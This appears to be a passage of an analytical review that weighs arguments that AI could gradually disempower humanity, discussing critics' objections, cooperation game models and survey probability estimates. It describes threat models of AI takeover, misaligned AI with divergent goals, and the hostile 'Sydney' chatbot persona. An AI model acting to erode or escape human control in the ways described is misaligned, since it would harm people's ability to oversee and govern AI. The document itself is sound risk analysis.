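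A sceptic could also point out that rich countries support many people who will never work. One reply is that the state supports these people because it needs the work of their relatives and friends. If so, they might lose that support once the state no longer needed anyone's work.

The evidence that AI will remove the need for people is less direct. Kulveit and colleagues cite Porter and Machery's finding that readers could not tell AI-written poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more highly. They also describe "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, and companies trained later models on that writing. Models from other companies can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This is a real case of a cultural pattern that persists partly because machines reproduce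 it easily, but much of its spread was due to people.

The paper includes a simplified economic model in which AI takes over human tasks until none are left. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do everything. If the model is right, several years of rising wages would be weak evidence that people will remain necessary. The model also makes the premise harder to test, because both rising and falling wages would fit it.

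The tobacco industry is an example of economic power becoming political and cultural power. But many governments later taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, and public opinion turned against smoking. So harmful influence can spread from one system to another, but the other systems can also counteract it.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the system people use to make a correction can become more dangerous. For example, a government that protects citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they can read and say. If citizens respond by demanding more direct control of the government, AI that shapes their opinions gains more influence over the government. This is a good reason to expect some corrections to fail, but it doesn't show that most will.

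Even if losses reinforce one another, they need not continue until people have no influence left. Suppose people lose 10 points on an index of human influence that starts at 100, and each point lost causes a further loss of g points in the next round. If g is below 1, the total loss is

10 + 10g + 10g² + … = 10 / (1 − g).

The total is 20 points if g is 0.5 and 50 points if g is 0.8. It approaches 100 if g is 0.9, and if g is 1 or more, people eventually lose everything. The argument for permanent disempowerment therefore depends on the reinforcement being strong, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate its strength.

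The premise that nobody can easily stop the process is the hardest to support with evidence, because it concerns attempts nobody has made yet. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, including mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. A limit that greatly reduces profits gives companies a strong reason to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind.

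Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but they write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. The lack of a plan in 2025 is weak evidence about what people will be able to do in 2045, especially since few researchers had worked on the problem.

### Jedlička on organised resistance

In August 2026, Jedlička objected that the feedback in the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh always makes things worse. He thinks people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on AI use. Jedlička adds that AI may now threaten highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

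The charge that the accounts ignore resistance is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect. Jedlička acknowledges this but considers the treatment too brief. Duvenaud develops the point in his interview with Wiblin. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs from AI and then find no workable way to do so. If 30% or 40% of people had lots of free time to protest, he thinks the state would either restrict protest or collapse.

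Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and most readers would probably agree. But he then calls the forecasts in this class of accounts "rather unlikely", which is a claim about probability and needs more support. He also says that the accounts are unlikely to unfold exactly as described, but that is also true of any detailed account in which resistance succeeds.

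To conclude that disempowerment is unlikely because these accounts leave out resistance, Jedlička would have to show that resistance is likely and usually works. Suppose the chance of disempowerment is 40% without organised resistance, and such resistance has an 80% chance of developing.

| Effect of resistance | Chance of disempowerment if people resist | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| It usually succeeds | 10% | 16% |
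| It makes little difference | 35% | 36% |
| It provokes a crackdown | 50% | 48% |

Jedlička's historical examples support the 80% much better than they support the first row. Both groups of machine-breakers resisted, but he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also writes that suppressed uprisings can strengthen the existing order, that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. These concessions are reasonable, but they leave him without a good case that disempowerment is unlikely.

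In the index of influence, too, adding resistance to the story could either prevent the outcome or only delay it. If resistance lowered g from 0.9 to 0.5, the total loss would fall from 100 points to 20. But if resistance lowered g from 1.3 to 1.1, people would still lose all 100 points, in eight rounds instead of six.

Jedlička makes a stronger argument about differences between countries. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that is global and permanent, but Europe, China and the United States have different laws, economies and traditions. He thinks the European Union may cope better with job losses because of its history of protecting workers. If three blocs each had an independent 50% chance of disempowerment, the chance of it happening in all three would be 12.5%.

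However, the blocs compete, so their outcomes are not independent. If Europe kept people in charge and became much weaker as a result, its citizens might lose influence anyway. In the extreme case, where the same competitive pressure decides the result everywhere, the chance that people lose influence in all three blocs is 50%. Jedlička's point should lower the estimate of someone who had treated the world as a single society, but by less than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

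### Whether people would see it coming

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how societies could manage the transition to advanced AI, raises a different doubt in rough notes on the paper. He argues that people will understand a gradual problem better as it develops and can then respond with help from advanced AI. If everyone were losing power, they would all have a strong reason to stop it. He finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose control, because there are few of them and they could ask truthful AI systems for advice.

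Someone else at Forethought similarly doubted, in an online comment, that people would fail to act. The commenter also thought that the more likely versions of gradual disempowerment might be alien rather than bad, and that the bad versions would be hard to prevent. Only the first point bears on how probable disempowerment is. Whether an alien future is bad is a question of values, and the difficulty of preventing a bad one matters for deciding how to spend time and money.

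Another participant replied that foreseeing the harm would not be enough to prevent it, because it arises from a social dilemma in which each party gains by doing what hurts them all. Davidson answers that the parties would face the dilemma repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke an agreement.

A simple model shows when this would work. Each year, two countries choose whether to limit how much they delegate to AI. Each gains 3 points if both set limits and 1 point if neither does. If only one sets limits, it gains nothing and the other gains 5. In any single year, a country does better by not setting limits, whatever the other does.

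Now suppose that once one country breaks an agreement to limit AI, neither limits it again. If each country values a point next year at δ times a point this year, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it earns 5 points this year and 1 in each later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is better whenever δ is above 0.5, so even fairly impatient countries would cooperate.

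The agreement is less stable if breaking it could bring a permanent lead. Suppose a country that breaks it has a chance q of gaining 5 points every year from then on. Keeping the agreement is then better only if δ × (1 − q) is above 0.5. If q is 30%, δ must be above about 0.71. If q is 50%, the agreement fails no matter how patient the countries are.

Slow decline strengthens Davidson's case here, since delegating a little more to AI for one year is unlikely to bring a permanent lead. But the countries also have to detect violations. When Davidson tried to make the best opposing argument, he described countries that could not check one another's AI systems because inspections would reveal valuable secrets. He also imagined about 20 leading AI companies, and people who adopted ideologies that justified what they were already doing.

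Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected. This may be because he had imagined it, an effect Koehler's review describes. His reaction could also be reasonable, because the problem of inspection is a real reason to expect agreements to fail. He still thought the danger was small compared with others, so he considers the story coherent but improbable.

### Who loses influence

Davidson's other objection is about who would lose influence. If AI did all the work, people would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earned nothing for themselves, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn something, governments could tax it. He thinks this would concentrate power in a few people, and that the paper gives little reason to expect them to lose it too.

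Duvenaud replies that ownership may not protect people for long. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. He told Wiblin that humans who neither produced anything nor made decisions might lose their property rights in a much larger machine economy. He admitted that this is one of the less clear parts of the story and that humans might keep a small income forever.

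The decline of the aristocracy is evidence that a ruling group can lose influence without a revolution. It is weaker evidence that humans would lose influence to machines, because the aristocrats lost theirs to people with ambitions of their own. Machines that did only what their owners wanted would have no such ambitions.

Davidson therefore makes the narrower claim that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need AI with goals that differ somewhat from those of its users. AI systems with very different goals might take power suddenly, while people could ask systems that shared their goals to protect them. He doubts that a moderate difference would last for years, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on removing it.

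Kulveit has answered arguments of this kind by asking whose wishes the AI would follow. A powerful system will probably come from a company or government that has already been delegating work to weaker systems. The new system may serve that institution faithfully and still do little for ordinary citizens. This is a good reply if the concern is ordinary citizens, but it doesn't explain how the institution's leaders would lose their power.

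Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite AI alignment being technically solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Someone who put those dangers at 20% would therefore put this one at 2%. But the 2% excludes a future in which a few hundred people control the world's AI and everyone else has lost all influence. Voters would have good reason to call that disempowerment too, so the low estimate should not reassure them much.

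### Kulveit's reply about moving the difficulty

Kulveit thinks critics often avoid the problem by assuming that another part of society will solve it. If he says people will lose their economic power, critics reply that the state will redistribute income. If he says the state will have less reason to listen to people, they reply that democratic culture will hold it to account. If he says AI will change the culture, they suggest an economic or political remedy. Each answer is reasonable alone but relies on a system that may be failing for the same reason.

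This reply works against a critic who keeps naming new safeguards without asking whether they would still work. But it doesn't show that all the safeguards will fail, and a critic needs only one of them to hold. If the economy, the state and culture each had a 40% chance of failing to protect people, the chance that all three failed would be 6.4% if they were independent and 40% if they always failed together. Kulveit gives good reasons to think they aren't independent, so the chance should be above 6.4%, but he doesn't show how far above.

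He also suggests that some people avoid the argument because it makes them uncomfortable or doesn't suit their employers, though he presents this as a personal impression and says he doesn't know what is really going on. Even if he is right, a critic's motives don't affect whether the criticism is correct. One reader's simpler explanation is that people read a short summary, think the scenario unlikely and stop reading.

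Another reader found the paper's arguments too abstract to assess and wanted detailed examples of how the process might unfold. Someone else linked to a story they had written and put the chance of anything even roughly similar happening at 0.1%. A detailed example can help readers check whether one step would lead to the next, even if the events it describes will almost certainly never happen.

### What the published numbers refer to

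Duvenaud told Wiblin that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He used "doom" to mean a world in which almost everything he valued had been destroyed, even if some people survived in some form. When Wiblin asked how much of that risk came from sudden loss of control and how much from gradual disempowerment, Duvenaud gave only the total.

The two would be hard to separate in the future he considers most likely. He expects people to go some way towards gradual disempowerment before they fail to align an AI system or some faster takeover happens. Suppose his 75% consisted of 10 points for purely gradual decline, 20 for purely sudden takeover and 45 for a mixture. Gradual disempowerment would account for 10 points if only the pure cases were counted and 55 if the mixed ones were included.

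At least 60 percentage points of his total depend on which futures he considers good. He said the total would fall to perhaps 5% or 10% if he counted a future of flourishing competition between new kinds of beings as good, even if they replaced humanity. The remaining danger would be a permanent ruling power with mostly bad values. Two people who expect the same events but judge them differently could give estimates as far apart as 75% and 7%.

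The 70–80% isn't an upper limit on the probability of gradual disempowerment either, because people might lose their influence in a future that kept much of what Duvenaud values. It also measures something different from Critch's 50%, which refers to a gradual loss of control that ends in human extinction.

An older survey tried to separate the paths. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance which scenarios they considered most likely, and 75 replied. The respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then divide the probability among different scenarios:

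| Scenario, given an existential catastrophe from AI | Share of probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover by a superintelligence, or either part of Christiano's story | About 49% |
| War or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The slow part of Christiano's story and two other scenarios thus together received about half of the probability. The "other" category was large, and at least a few of the respondents who explained their "other" answers described variations on the named scenarios. Respondents may therefore have put some of their probability for slow decline under "other".

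These shares don't show how likely any of the scenarios was. If a respondent gave slow decline a 15% share and thought there was a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, their probability for slow decline was 1.5%. With the same share and a 50% chance of catastrophe, it was 7.5%.

The choice of respondents also matters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2014 survey found that people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. Clarke and his co-authors asked people who worked on AI safety and governance, so their results show what one specialised group thought in 2020. Their survey came before the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and the respondents may have changed their minds since.

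Bareis and colleagues share Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that precise numbers make guesses look objective, and they argue that people can judge how plausible these futures are but not how probable. Yet Duvenaud's figure led Wiblin to ask how it would change under different values, and the answer showed how much the figure depended on those values.

### Stories in which society adapts

People who expect society to adapt often treat this as the normal course of events, which needs no special explanation. But adaptation also requires particular things to happen. One of Davidson's suggestions is that governments could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money to invest, and let them spend only the returns. A hopeful story built around this idea might have five steps:

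1. Governments tax AI companies heavily while voters still have enough influence to demand it.
2. They use the money to give every citizen an investment that nobody can sell.
3. The largest countries agree not to attract companies by cutting these taxes.
4. Courts protect the investments even after citizens' work has lost its value.
5. Citizens use their income and honest AI advisers to keep politicians under control.

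A story in which people adapt and keep their influence is as coherent as the stories of decline. If each of its five steps had an independent 80% chance, its probability would be only 33%. That would not make disempowerment 67% likely, because people could keep their influence in other ways. Similarly, decline should not be dismissed because one version of it is improbable.

The investment is a mechanism because it would give people an income that didn't depend on a politician's generosity each year. But it works only if courts enforce people's ownership of it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to protect them. Kulveit's complaint about moving the difficulty elsewhere is fair here, because the story solves an economic problem by assuming the state will keep its promises.

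The best evidence for adaptation is the history of earlier technologies. Industrialisation caused great hardship, but workers in many countries later gained higher wages, the vote and public support when they were old or ill. A reader who starts from this record will expect people to adapt to AI as well.

If people won these gains because employers and governments needed their work, the record is weak evidence about a world in which nobody needs it. The record is much stronger evidence if they won mainly through moral persuasion and well-designed institutions. So when sceptics and believers argue about whether "this time is different", they are often disagreeing about whether institutions serve people because the institutions need them.

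In Jedlička's own account of the future, people who depend on the AI industry oppose a movement of people the industry has harmed. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that happens because people expect superhuman AI to arrive. Their reaction could become strong enough to redirect the technology or prevent it from arriving.

Strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage the data that AI companies use are evidence that resistance has begun. Psychological research on how people react when they feel their freedom is threatened suggests why they would resist. Jedlička's names for the two sides, "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", add detail but no evidence. He has little evidence for the most important steps, in which the movement becomes strong enough to change how companies and governments use AI, and that change preserves people's influence. He acknowledges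 this and says the timing and results of such upheavals are hard to predict. By his own standard, his account widens the range of plausible futures but doesn't show that adaptation is more probable than decline.

Many early events, such as large protests against AI, would fit both kinds of story. Better evidence would be a country keeping a costly limit on AI for ten years while its competitors had none. If the chance of this were 60% in a world where people keep their influence and 20% in one where they lose it, someone who had thought the two outcomes equally likely should, after seeing it, put the chance that people will keep their influence at 75%.
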